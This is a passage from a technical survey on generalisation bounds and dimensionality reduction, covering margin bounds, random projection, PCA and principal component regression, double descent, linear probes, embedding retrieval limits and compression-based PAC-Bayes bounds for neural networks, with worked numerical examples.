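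Grønlund and colleagues use almost the same data for their lower bound on large-margin classifiers. All their inputs share one feature, and each has another of its own. A weight vector of length 1 that keeps a margin of γ on the training set can put harmful weights on only about R²/γ² unseen features. The number of possible inputs is set to order n/ln n, so that about R²/γ² of them are likely to be missing from the sample. A bad large-margin classifier can then be wrong on all the missing inputs, which gives an error of order (R²/γ²)·ln(n)/n. Requiring a margin therefore reduces the possible error from nearly 100% to this level.

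Kabán (2019), in *Dimension-Free Error Bounds from Random Projections*, uses random projection as an analytic tool for a wider range of problems. The central quantity is **compressive distortion**, the distortion of a rule's loss under random projection. For each random matrix, the rule is compared with the classifier on the projected data whose losses are closest to its own. The compressive distortion is the average difference between their losses, over emails and matrices.

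The distortion can replace the flipping probability in the trade-off between flips and capacity. Unlike the flipping probability, it is zero for data in a 3-dimensional subspace whenever k is at least 3. If a share θ of the emails lies outside some k-dimensional subspace, the distortion is at most θ. Kabán shows that the bounds tighten when the data have this kind of geometry and otherwise return to the usual dependence on d.

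Bounds of this kind can also apply to learning on the original features, but the learner must then choose from a class of rules with low distortion, because unrestricted ERM could still return the bad filter.

### Reducing the length of the data more than the margin

A margin-maximising learner can gain from a reduction that lowers R²/γ². If the reduced data have radius R′ and margin γ′, the margin bound improves when

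R′/γ′ < R/γ.

Projecting onto orthogonal directions of length 1 cannot increase the margin, because every projected classifier corresponds to a weight vector of the same length on the original features. The projection can therefore tighten the bound only by reducing the radius. Random projection with the matrix A approximately preserves lengths, and at best approximately preserves the margin, so it does not systematically tighten the bound. To do that, a projection has to remove directions that add length to the emails but contribute little to the margin.

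The filter described above uses 10,000 features of +1 or −1 and gives equal weight to 400 words, of which at least 240 point to the correct label in every email. Each email's feature vector has length 100 and the margin is 4, so R²/γ² is 625. If the designer knows from earlier data that the other 9,600 words are noise and removes them, the margin stays at 4 but the length falls to 20, so R²/γ² falls to 25. With 100,000 training emails, the margin bound falls from 16.2% to 3.6%.

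The selection need not be perfect. Suppose the designer keeps 1,000 words, including only 100 of the 400 informative ones, and that in every email at least 60 of those 100 point to the correct label. The margin halves to 2, but the length falls to 31.6, so R²/γ² is 250 and the bound is 10.4%. The guarantee improves even though the reduction discards three quarters of the informative words, because the squared length shrinks by a larger factor than the squared margin.

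The calculation with R′ is valid only if the map does not depend on the training set. For example, projecting onto a separating weight vector learned from that set could lower R²/γ² almost to 1 without adding any information. For maps that depend on the training set, the ordinary margin bound holds only with the original R.

### Data with a few high-variance directions

Sometimes neither the number of features nor R²/γ² is small, but most of the variation lies in a few directions. Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2013), in *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning*, introduce a measure for this case. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the average squared lengths of the emails along their principal directions, without centring. The **margin-adapted dimension** k_γ is the smallest k for which

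λ_(k+1) + … + λ_d ≤ γ²k.

k_γ is never larger than d, or than the average squared length of the emails divided by γ² and rounded up, and it can be far smaller than both. Sabato and colleagues give an example with 1,001 independent features, each with mean zero. The first has variance 1,000 and the others have variance 0.001 each. With γ = 1, both d and the average squared length divided by γ² are 1,001. But the 1,000 small variances add up to 1, so k_γ is 1.

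Sabato and colleagues study learners that minimise the share of training emails with margin at most γ. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, order k_γ/ε² examples are enough to bring the true error within ε of the lowest achievable share of such emails. The proof splits the weight vector into two parts. In the k directions with the most variance, the dimension k measures capacity, regardless of the length of the weights. In the remaining directions, capacity depends on the lengths of the weights and the data, as in the margin bound. The two capacities add up, so k_γ is the value of k at which they are about equal.

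They also prove a lower bound of order k_γ for data with light tails and features that are independent, possibly after a rotation. If a random sample of m emails can be given every labelling with margin γ, a learner that breaks ties badly can fail with m/2 examples. Every such labelling is possible if, for example, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the emails is at least mγ². If the email vectors are orthogonal and all have length R, this condition becomes m ≤ R²/γ², the limit from the signed-sum argument. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 1/ε², so k_γ is a better guide to the number of examples needed for a fixed, moderate error than for a very small one.

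The guarantee applies to learning on all the original features, so the learner need not run PCA or even estimate the variances. However, the same variances show when PCA would do little harm. Suppose w has length 1 and margin γ on every email, and PCA keeps the first k directions. For the projection to change a label, the discarded directions must have contributed at least γ to the email's score. Their average squared contribution is at most λ_(k+1), so by Markov's inequality the projection flips at most a share

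λ_(k+1)/γ²

of the labels.

In the example with 1,001 features, PCA to one dimension would flip at most 0.1% of labels if some w has margin 1. Only two classifiers through the origin remain after the projection, one for each sign, so with 1,000 emails the bound for a finite class limits the gap between training error and true error to 4.7 percentage points. On the original data, the VC bound and the ordinary margin bound are both vacuous at this sample size. The calculation requires fitting PCA to separate data.

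### When reduction does not help

A small k_γ does not mean that PCA to k_γ dimensions is safe. Suppose 100 independent noise features have variance 100 each, and one more feature is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate email. For γ = 1, the margin-adapted dimension is 100. PCA to 100 dimensions keeps all the noise and discards the only useful feature, so every classifier on the reduced data has error 1/2. The ratio λ₁₀₁/γ² in the formula is 1, which is a sign of this risk. Removing the 100 directions with the most variance instead would reduce the average squared length from 10,001 to 1 and keep the whole margin, but a designer could not tell from the variances alone that those directions are noise.

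PCA also helps little when all directions vary equally. With 10,000 independent features of variance γ² each, k_γ is 5,000, and a large-sample approximation shows that a learner that breaks ties badly can fail with about 1,250 examples. The variances alone do not determine how many examples a problem needs. Sabato and colleagues construct two light-tailed distributions with the same variances and the same labelling rule. Learning takes on the order of d examples under one and only log₂(1/δ), rounded up, under the other.

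In the easy distribution, the first feature is the label. Half of the emails have +1 or −1 in every feature, and the other half are zero in every feature except the first. An email of the second type has margin 1 only if all the weight is on the first feature, so one such email is enough to find the perfect classifier. The difficult distribution has no such emails because its features are never zero. Therefore, when features are not independent, a large k_γ does not prove that a problem is hard.

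When the margin is small, the flipping bound can require more dimensions than the data already has. With 10,000 features, 100,000 emails and a 2.5% probability of failure, it requires fewer than 10,000 dimensions only if the cosine margin is above 0.055. At a margin of 0.05, it requires about 12,200. Random projection may still work in a particular case, for instance if the emails lie near a subspace of few dimensions, but the margin alone does not guarantee it.

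With enough data, the original bound is already small, so projection can tighten it only slightly. In the table of three guarantees, projection lowers the VC bound by only 0.3 percentage points when there are 100 million emails. Kabán and Durrant designed their bounds for settings where there may be fewer examples than features.

If the data are not separable with a margin, projection can make the guarantee worse. More data reduce the capacity term, but not the term for flips caused by a fixed projection. For example, projecting emails from 10,000 features to 1,600 dimensions, with a cosine of 0.1 for every email, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, lowers the capacity term by about 60/√n but adds 0.0067 for flips. Above about 80 million emails, the increase is larger than the decrease. Increasing k as the data set grows avoids this, but the projection then removes fewer dimensions.

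### Conditions to check

The following conditions determine whether a reduction improves a guarantee. They are based on upper bounds on error, so a reduction that fails one of them may still lower the actual error.

1. The map is independent of the training set. Only then can k, or k + 1 with an offset, replace the original VC dimension, and R′ replace R.
2. The original VC bound is still too large for the purpose. For zero training error and classifiers through the origin, calculate (2/n)·(d·log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)). If this is already below the acceptable error, a better guarantee is unnecessary.
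3. For random projection of separable data, 2·ln(n/δ)/γ² is well below d. Here γ is the cosine margin.
4. For random projection of data that are not separable, F/δ is smaller than c·(√(d/n) − √(k/n)), apart from the small δ term under each root. F is the probability that the projection flips a correct label.
5. If the learner already finds a large margin, the projected VC bound (2/n)·(k·log₂(2en/k) + log₂(2/δ)) is below 2R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Otherwise the margin bound on the original features is at least as good.
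6. If the learner will also maximise the margin after the reduction, R′/γ′ is below R/γ.
7. For PCA, λ_(k+1)/γ² is small compared with the acceptable error. A high share of retained variance does not ensure this, because the discarded directions may still carry the margin.

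## What experiments show about reducing dimension

The conditions for a better guarantee do not establish how often real data meet them, or whether the error on new data falls when they do. Some published experiments compute a bound, others measure the error on held-out data, and a few are mainly about running time. A projection can improve one of these measures and make another worse.

### Bounds computed on real data

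*On Generalization Bounds, Projection Profile, and Margin Distribution* (Garg, Har-Peled and Roth, 2002) computed bounds for real language and vision tasks. One task, with 17,000 features, was spelling correction in context, such as deciding whether a writer meant "bored" or "board". The classifier used all the features, and random projection appeared only in the analysis. The bound is the sum of the training error, a VC term for k dimensions, and a term for the labels that a random projection to k dimensions would flip. It uses the k that makes this sum smallest.

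Garg and colleagues reported bounds below 0.5 with 1,000 to 5,000 examples. The ordinary VC bound for such problems was far above 1, and the older margin bound was higher still. A common form of the VC term is √((k·(ln(2n/k) + 1) + ln(4/δ))/n). This is about 0.34 for k = 100, n = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, so the total can be below 0.5 if the projection flips few labels.

These figures no longer count as guarantees. Kabán and Durrant report an error in the proof and add that even the original bound is usually above 1. Kabán could repair the proof only under a strong extra assumption that must hold for every training set of the given size. Garg and colleagues themselves noticed that Winnow, an algorithm that updates weights by multiplying them, produced worse margins than the perceptron but consistently predicted better. Choosing between the two by a margin-based bound would therefore mean picking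 the wrong one.

Kabán and Durrant proved a replacement. For a k fixed in advance, every linear classifier through the origin satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ average of min(1, 2f) + 1.6·√(k/n) + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Here f is the probability that a random projection to k dimensions leaves a training example on the wrong side of the hyperplane. To test the theory, they trained a classifier to minimise the first term on six small public data sets, without reducing the number of features. In each of 50 runs they trained on half the data and measured the error on the other half. The table compares the classifier's test error with that of a linear support vector machine and that of a method that directly minimises the number of training errors.

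| Data set | Examples | Features | Bound minimiser | Support vector machine | Fewest training errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 690 | 14 | 13.7% | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| German | 1,000 | 24 | 26.0% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Haberman | 306 | 3 | 26.5% | 28.5% | 26.8% |
| Parkinsons | 195 | 22 | 14.1% | 22.1% | 14.1% |
| PlRelax | 182 | 12 | 28.5% | 36.1% | 29.9% |
| Sonar | 208 | 60 | 25.6% | 27.1% | 24.5% |

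The bound minimiser beat the support vector machine by a statistically significant amount on every data set except Sonar. However, the method in the last column came within two percentage points of the bound minimiser on every data set and matched or beat it on two. Much of the advantage over the support vector machine may therefore come from counting classification mistakes rather than from projection.

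The experiment also doesn't show that the bound predicts the size of the error. On the three smallest data sets, half the data gave only 91 to 104 training examples. With n that small, the last two terms of the formula add up to more than 0.55 for δ = 0.05, even with k = 1 and before counting any mistakes. The bound as a whole was therefore vacuous on these data sets, although its first term was a good quantity to minimise.

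A poor classifier can also have a tight bound. Boutin and Coupkova (2021), in *Optimality and complexity of classification by random projection*, analyse a learner that projects the data onto many random lines, finds the best cutoff on each and keeps the line with the fewest training errors. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 lines and δ = 0.05, their bound on the gap between training error and true error is 0.13, while the comparable VC bound for linear classifiers on 100 features is 0.72.

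Suppose the 100 features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and some hyperplane through the origin separates the classes perfectly. The best of 1,000 random lines typically has a cosine of only about 0.34 with the direction perpendicular to that hyperplane, giving an error of about 39%. ERM over all linear classifiers makes no training errors, and its VC bound guarantees a true error of at most 18%. Choosing among the random lines gives a smaller gap between training and true error, but a much larger true error.

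### Support vector machines after random projection

Paul, Boutsidis and colleagues (2013), in *Random Projections for Support Vector Machines*, measured the margin, test error and running time before and after projection. Their main real data were 295 text-classification problems, each with 150 to 280 documents and 10,000 to 40,000 words as features. They used ten-fold cross-validation and repeated each experiment with ten random matrices. The table gives averages for one of their three kinds of random matrix; the other two gave nearly the same errors and margins.

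| Dimensions, k | Test error | Margin | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 24.6% | 1.66 | 0.95 s |
| 256 | 22.9% | 1.88 | 1.46 s |
| 512 | 21.4% | 1.98 | 2.83 s |
| All words | 17.4% | 2.09 | 4.85 s |

Even with 512 dimensions after projection, the classifier made nearly a quarter more mistakes than with all the words, although Paul and colleagues describe the accuracy as essentially the same as with the full data. The benefit was speed. Projecting synthetic data with 300 examples and 20,000 features to 1,024 dimensions made the whole procedure 25 times faster.

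They proved that if k is somewhat larger than the rank of the data matrix, the squared radius of the data grows by at most a factor of 1 + ε and the squared margin shrinks by at most a factor of 1 − ε. They did not measure the radius. With k = 512, the average margin was only 5% lower than on the full data, while the error rose by four points. The average is a crude measure because the margins varied so much between problems that a few large ones dominate it.

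These experiments give little evidence about whether projection helps by lowering the VC dimension. Each classifier had at most 252 training documents, and the VC dimension was 129 even with k = 128, so the VC bound was vacuous before and after every projection.

In a third experiment, Paul and colleagues used 492,516 genetic markers to predict where 2,250 people came from. After they projected the data to at most 2,048 dimensions, the error was close to 2% for five world regions and 20% for about 50 populations. The original data did not fit into memory, so they could not train a classifier without projection, and there is no error on the full data for comparison.

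### Discarding directions or shrinking them

In regression the learner predicts a number, such as a house price, and error is usually measured as the average squared difference from the true value. **Principal component regression (PCR)** runs PCA on the features and then fits the outcome by least squares on only the first k components. **Ridge regression** keeps every direction but penalises large weights by minimising the average squared training error plus λ‖w‖².

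The two methods treat a principal direction with variance s differently. PCR multiplies its least-squares weight by 1 or 0, and ridge regression multiplies it by s/(s + λ). Suppose the true weight is β and the outcomes contain noise of variance σ². Keeping the full least-squares weight adds σ²/n to the error, since the weight has fitted some noise, and dropping the direction adds sβ². Using a fraction c of the weight adds

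(1 − c)²·sβ² + c²·σ²/n.

Unless β or σ is zero, the best c lies strictly between 0 and 1, so shrinking a single direction by the right amount beats both keeping it unchanged and discarding it. But ridge regression has only one λ for all directions, which can be a serious limitation.

The table shows both possibilities for 2,000 examples, 1,000 directions and σ² = 1. The errors are averages over the training inputs with fresh noise, excluding the noise's own contribution.

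| Data | Least squares on everything | Best PCR | Best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variances are 1, and the outcome depends equally on every direction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| One direction with variance 1 determines the outcome, and 999 with variance 0.1 are irrelevant | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |

In the second row, a λ large enough to suppress the 999 noisy weights also shrinks the one that matters. PCR avoids this trade-off and does about 160 times better.

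PCR can never lose by that much in this setting. *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression* (Dhillon, Foster and colleagues, 2011) shows that its error is at most four times that of ridge regression. The bound holds when PCR keeps the directions with s ≥ λ. In each of those directions, ridge regression uses at least half of the least-squares weight, so its error is at least a quarter of PCR's noise error, σ²/n. In each of the others, ridge regression removes more than half of the weight, so its error is at least a quarter of the error sβ² that PCR incurs by discarding the direction.

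PCA also has to estimate the directions from the sample, which makes prediction on new inputs harder. Green and Romanov (2024), in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*, derive the exact test error of PCR when the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion, and check their formulas in simulations with at most 400 examples. Ridge regression with the best λ always beats PCR with the best k if all features are independent with equal variance, but PCR does better if one direction has a large enough variance and determines the outcome.

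How much variance a direction needs for the first principal component to align with it depends on the number of features. Suppose there are four times as many features as examples, and every direction has variance 1 except one with variance τ. For τ up to 3, the first principal component of a large sample is practically unrelated to that direction. For τ = 5, the squared cosine between them is only 0.375. Even though a single direction determines the outcome, the best number of components to keep, k, can be one, all of them or some share in between. This is because the weaker sample components each contain a little of that direction and can add up to a large part of it.

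Green and Romanov warn against the common habit of plotting the variances of the principal components and discarding every component after the visible drop. Statisticians have disagreed for decades about whether it is safe to drop low-variance components. Mosteller and Tukey defended the practice on the grounds that "nature can be tricky, but not downright mean", but Jolliffe presented real data sets in which such components mattered. In Green and Romanov's simulated time series, principal component regression did somewhat better than ridge regression when the outcome followed the highest-variance directions, and somewhat worse when it followed the lowest-variance ones.

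Even with the best choice of k, PCR can leave an error in the directions it keeps. *De-floored Principal Component Regression* (Peng Zhao, 2026) studies data with many weak features, which together add a nearly constant amount a to every variance that PCA measures. PCR divides by the inflated variance, so a direction whose own variance is s gets only s/(s + a) of its proper weight. With 100 examples and 10,000 irrelevant features of variance 0.01 each, a is 1, and PCR halves the weight of a useful direction with s = 1. Subtracting an estimate of a before dividing removes most of this bias. Zhao proves that, for some data of this kind, the corrected method's error becomes negligible compared with ordinary PCR's, whatever k PCR uses.

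### Double descent

As the number of features grows, the test error of least squares often climbs to a sharp peak where there are about as many features as training examples, then falls again. This pattern is called **double descent**. Beyond the peak, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and the usual choice is the shortest.

A calculation shows the effect. Suppose there are 100 training examples and 1,000 independent, normally distributed features of variance 1. The outcome is a weighted sum of all the features, with no noise, and has variance 1. Someone projects the data onto k random orthogonal directions before fitting. The parts of the outcome that depend on the discarded directions then act as noise of variance 1 − k/1,000. The average test error is

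(1 − k/1,000)·(1 + k/(99 − k))

for k below 99. For k above 101 it is

(k/1,000)·(1 − 100/k) + (1 − k/1,000)·(1 + 100/(k − 101)).

The table compares this with PCR on the same data. PCR takes its k directions from the training inputs. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Dimensions, k | Random directions | Principal components of the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 1.92 | 0.95 |
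| 90 | 10.0 | 0.91 |
| 110 | 10.8 | not possible |
| 200 | 1.71 | not possible |
| 500 | 1.03 | not possible |
| 1,000 (no reduction) | 0.90 | not possible |

Whether a random projection helps depends on the original number of dimensions. Going from 110 dimensions to 10 cuts the error from 10.8 to 1.1, but going from 1,000 to 200 nearly doubles it. A VC bound rises steadily with the number of features, so it does not predict the second descent, where error falls again as more features are added.

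*Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions* (Huang, Hogg and Villar, 2020) traces the peak to directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. Least squares divides by the variance in each direction, so when the variance is tiny, a little noise can produce a very large weight. When k is close to n, a map chosen without using the data almost always leaves such a direction. PCA on the training inputs discards the directions with the least variance first.

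PCA's second advantage in the example is that its components are uncorrelated in the training set, so discarding some does not distort the weights of the rest. Random directions are correlated by chance in a sample of 100, so some of the discarded signal ends up in the weights of the directions that remain. The error of PCR with k components is 1 − k/1,000, which has no peak. With all 100 components, PCR is the same as the shortest perfect fit on all 1,000 features, so both have an error of 0.90.

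PCA fitted to the training inputs has a much lower test error here than the random map, although a VC guarantee for k dimensions applies only to the random map.

Xu and Hsu (2019), in *On the number of variables to use in principal component regression*, found double descent in PCR, but they used the true principal directions of the distribution. Those directions do not depend on the sample, so they behave like the random directions near the peak. Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024), in *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, proved a large-sample formula for PCR with directions estimated from the data, for the case where a few directions have high variance. Simulations with ten high-variance directions confirmed that the peak disappears, but this happens only if k is small enough. When there are as many features as examples, keeping every component is the same as ordinary least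 squares, which has the peak. Green and Romanov still see a peak when PCR keeps a large fixed share of the components.

Ridge regression also removes the peak, because adding λ to every variance prevents division by values near zero. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, PCR had a lower test error than random projections to more than n dimensions when neither used a penalty. With a penalty, the random projections did well too. Someone who already tunes λ has little need to reduce the dimension only to avoid the peak.

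### Features from trained networks

Neural networks turn an image or a text into several hundred or several thousand numbers, called activations. A **linear probe** is a linear classifier trained on these activations while the network stays fixed. Probes are a natural place to try dimensionality reduction because they are linear classifiers with many inputs.

In *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025) measured the test accuracy of such classifiers before and after projection. They used two image networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), and the language model BERT. Each image task had 100 classes. BERT classified pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the results for the smallest k they tried.

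| Network | All features | Smallest k | Random projection | PCA | Learned projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.40% (2,048) | 128 | 80.19% | 81.21% | 80.51% |
| ViT | 94.02% (768) | 64 | 93.28% | 93.98% | 93.42% |
| BERT | 83.74% (768) | 64 | 83.64% | 83.70% | 83.98% |

Their abstract gives the loss as around 1% for compression up to 16 times, but the loss was 2.2 points for ResNet-50, the only case of 16-fold compression. Each experiment used a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

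Part of the loss for ResNet-50 probably has nothing to do with dimension. PCA to 1,024 dimensions lowered accuracy from 82.40% to 81.42%, and going down to 128 lowered it by only another 0.2 points. The learned projection to 512 dimensions reached 80.56%, which Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov attribute to overfitting. But with only 100 classes, a learned linear map to 512 dimensions followed by a linear classifier can represent every linear classifier on the original 2,048 features. It therefore has the same capacity as the baseline, so differences in training are a likelier explanation.

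The networks had also been trained on the same labels before the projection, and that training had already separated the classes. This makes it less surprising that 64 random dimensions are enough for BERT to distinguish three well-separated classes than it would be for raw text features. The projection also doesn't necessarily save computation. For ResNet-50, the full linear classifier has about 205,000 weights, while the random matrix alone has about 262,000 entries. The projection does save storage when a system has to keep the features of many images.

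In theory, reducing dimension can help more when labels are scarce, and a designer can fit PCA to the activations of unlabelled text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes with few labels, among other difficult settings. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text, and a probe can then use just a few of them. The paper compared these probes with others, including probes on the full activations and on their principal components. The sparse features had better test results on some data sets, but adding them to the well-tuned ordinary probes already available brought no consistent improvement, even with few labels, where in theory they were most likely to help.

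### Search engines and the number of dimensions

Many search systems represent each document and each query by a vector, called an embedding, and return the documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's. Shorter embeddings save storage and time. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) use sign-rank to argue that shorter embeddings also limit which sets of documents any query can return.

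In two dimensions, Radon's theorem gives a simple version of this limit. Suppose one query returns documents A and B as its top two, and another returns C and D. For the first query, A and B both score higher than C and D, so any weighted average of A and B scores higher than any weighted average of C and D. If the line segment from A to B crossed the one from C to D, the crossing point would be a weighted average of both pairs and would have to score higher than itself, which is impossible. So the segments joining pairs that queries can return never cross, and n points in the plane allow at most 3n − 6 non-crossing segments. With 46 documents, queries can return at most 132 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

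Weller and colleagues tested higher dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly to fit the test queries, without a language model. At each dimension they tried, this could no longer produce every pair of documents once the number of documents passed a certain limit. They also built a data set of very simple questions about who likes what. The top 100 results from leading embedding models contained fewer than 20% of the relevant documents. This is a retrieval result and doesn't involve a generalisation bound.

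The number of dimensions is not the only obstacle, because in exact arithmetic four dimensions are enough for every pair of documents to be the top two results for some query, however many documents there are. If each document number t has the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴), then for any pair a and b, some query vector gives document t the score −(t − a)²(t − b)², plus a constant that is the same for all documents. Without the constant, the score is zero for a and b and negative for every other document.

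But the scores are almost tied. With 46 documents, the query for documents 44 and 46 gives document 45 a score only 1 lower than theirs. The longest document vector has a length of about 4.5 million, and the query vector has a length of about 364,000. Relative to the product of these lengths, the difference in score is less than one part in a trillion, far too small for the 32-bit numbers such systems commonly use. A practical system needs enough dimensions to separate the right documents from the wrong ones by a usable margin.

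## Neural networks and bounds based on compressed parameters

For linear classifiers, the VC dimension equals the number of weights, counting the offset as a weight. A neural network can have a VC dimension far larger than its number of weights. Networks consist of layers of units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units, plus an offset. In many networks the unit then replaces a negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU, which makes the network's output a piecewise linear function of its input. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of such a network with W weights and L layers lies between

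c·W·L·log(W/L) and C·W·L·log W,

where c and C are constants.

The lower limit comes from storing labels in the binary digits of the weights, much as the sine-wave class stores them in its single parameter. Let each input be a pair of numbers, the first from 1 to 10,000 and the second from 1 to 10. The first layer uses the first number to select one of 10,000 weights, and the later layers read the binary digit at the position given by the second number and output it as the label. Depth matters because reading more digits takes more layers. By the formula of Bartlett and colleagues, a network with 28 layers and 10,332 weights can label inputs this way, so it shatters all 100,000 pairs.

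Their upper limit can be calculated for a real network. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. A network with three hidden layers of 150 units and a two-class output has 506,401 weights on these images, about ten per training image. The formula gives it a VC dimension of at most about 33 million. At that value, the VC bound for zero training error falls to 10% only with about 6.7 billion training images. Even if the VC dimension were no larger than the number of weights, it would take about 100 million images to reach 10%.

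### Random labels

A loose upper limit might overstate what networks can do on real images. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the labels of standard image data sets with random ones and training ordinary networks on the result. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and the same networks predicted well on new images when trained on the real labels.

A class that can fit random labels on the actual training images has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, so bounds based on it are vacuous. Better constants would not help, because the class and the images were the same in both experiments, and no measure that depends only on these two can explain why one network generalised and the other did not.

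One could instead apply uniform convergence only to the rules that training finds on typical data. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in 2019 that even this can fail. In a simple linear example of the failure, each email has one informative feature, +14 for spam and −14 for legitimate email, and a million noise features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A learner multiplies each of 1,000 training emails by its label, adds the results and uses the sum as its weight vector.

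On a new email, the informative feature adds 14 × 14 × 1,000 = 196,000 to the score for the correct label. The noise adds or subtracts about 32,000, so the true error is less than one in a billion. Reversing the sign of every noise feature in the training set gives a set exactly as likely as the original. But each email's noise now subtracts about a million from the score for its correct label, so the filter gets all 1,000 emails wrong.

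A bound that holds for all typical training sets and all rules learned from them has to cover this filter together with the reversed set. It must therefore allow a gap of nearly 1, although the filter is almost perfect. (The reversed set makes training error too high, which is the harmless direction, but the usual proofs limit the gap in both directions.)

A simpler filter can still have a guarantee. There are about two million rules that look only at the sign of one feature, and the one using the informative feature makes no training errors. The finite-class bound limits its true error to 1.8%. This guarantee covers the simple filter, not the sum that the learner returned.

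### Counting bits instead of rules

The finite-class bound treats all M rules alike. Suppose we instead give each rule h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data, and allow it a share δP(h) of the failure probability. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

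If the prior is equal for all M rules, ln(1/P(h)) is ln M. We can get a useful unequal prior from a code in which no description is the beginning of another. If the code describes h in ℓ bits, we can set P(h) = 2^(−ℓ), because these probabilities add up to at most 1. The term ln(1/P(h)) is then ℓ ln 2, or about 0.693ℓ. It depends only on the length of the chosen rule's description, so the class can be enormous.

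PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a learner that draws its rule at random from a distribution Q. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from Q to P, which measures how far Q is from the prior P. The divergence can be much smaller than ln(1/P(h)) when many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, because the description doesn't have to specify one of them exactly.

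Unlike VC dimension, description length distinguishes real labels from random ones. Given the images, a network that fits a list of labels perfectly describes that list. Only a tiny share of random lists can be shortened much, because there are far fewer short descriptions than lists. Random labels for CIFAR-10 contain about 166,000 bits, or 20.3 kilobytes, so a network that fits them takes about that many bits to describe. The square-root term is then 1.07, which makes the bound vacuous, as it should be for labels that nobody can predict.

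### Projecting the weights

Half a million weights stored at 32 bits each take 16 million bits, which makes the square-root term about 10.6 for CIFAR-10. A useful bound therefore needs a much shorter description of the weights. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) obtained a shorter description by projecting the weights instead of the features.

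They write the list of all weights as

θ = θ₀ + Bz,

where θ₀ is a random starting point, B is a random matrix with d′ columns, and z is a list of d′ numbers. Training changes only z, so the weights stay in a random d′-dimensional subspace shifted to pass through θ₀. Anyone who knows the random seed can rebuild θ₀ and B, so a description of the network needs only z.

For a linear classifier through the origin with θ₀ = 0, projecting the weights is the same as projecting the features. For a neural network the two differ, and projecting the weights leaves the input images unchanged.

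A small d′ alone does not guarantee low capacity, so Lotfi and colleagues round every entry of z to one of q values, which they learn along with z. They then use arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on common values. If H is the average number of bits per entry under an ideal code, the description takes at most

⌈d′·H⌉ + q·(16 + ⌈log₂ d′⌉) + 2

bits. The middle term stores the q values and how often each one occurs.

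Their best bound for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, uses d′ = 1,000 and q = 7. H is at most log₂ 7, or 2.81, so the formula gives at most 2,992 bits. Marking the end of the description takes about 23 more, and recording which of the tried settings won takes about 10. With 3,025 bits and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is

√((0.693 × 3,025 + 3.0)/120,000) ≈ 0.132.

The true error is therefore at most 13.2 percentage points above the training error. Lotfi and colleagues use a tighter PAC-Bayes inequality, which gives an upper bound of 11.6% on the true error, with the training error already included.

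### From intrinsic dimension to image classifiers

In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced training in a random subspace to measure how hard a task is. They increased the subspace's dimension, d′, until the restricted network did about as well as the full one, and called that value the task's **intrinsic dimension**.

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy had by then published the first non-vacuous bound for a neural network, a bound of 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) extended such guarantees to ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, by compressing trained networks with standard engineering methods. The table compares this approach with that of Lotfi and colleagues. The last column gives results for networks whose training started from weights learned on a different data set.

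| Data set | Error from guessing | 2018 bound | 2022 bound | 2022 bound with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 46% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 91.6% | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | – |

The 2018 paper calls its bounds "far from tight". It suggests that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy on ImageNet would have a sharp bound if it could be compressed to 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size achieved. The formula above would then limit the true error to about 36%, close to the 30% test error.

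Lotfi and colleagues also obtained much lower bounds by training a network on part of the data, using its weights as θ₀, and calculating the bound on the rest. The bounds were 1.4% for MNIST, 16.6% for CIFAR-10 and 40.9% for ImageNet. The best d′ was zero in every case, so nothing was learned after the first stage, and each bound was essentially the one for a held-out test set.

The bounds without such a head start reflect structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, the bound was 100% for every d′. On the original images, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, had a better bound than a plain network with the same number of weights. Shuffling the pixels removed this advantage.

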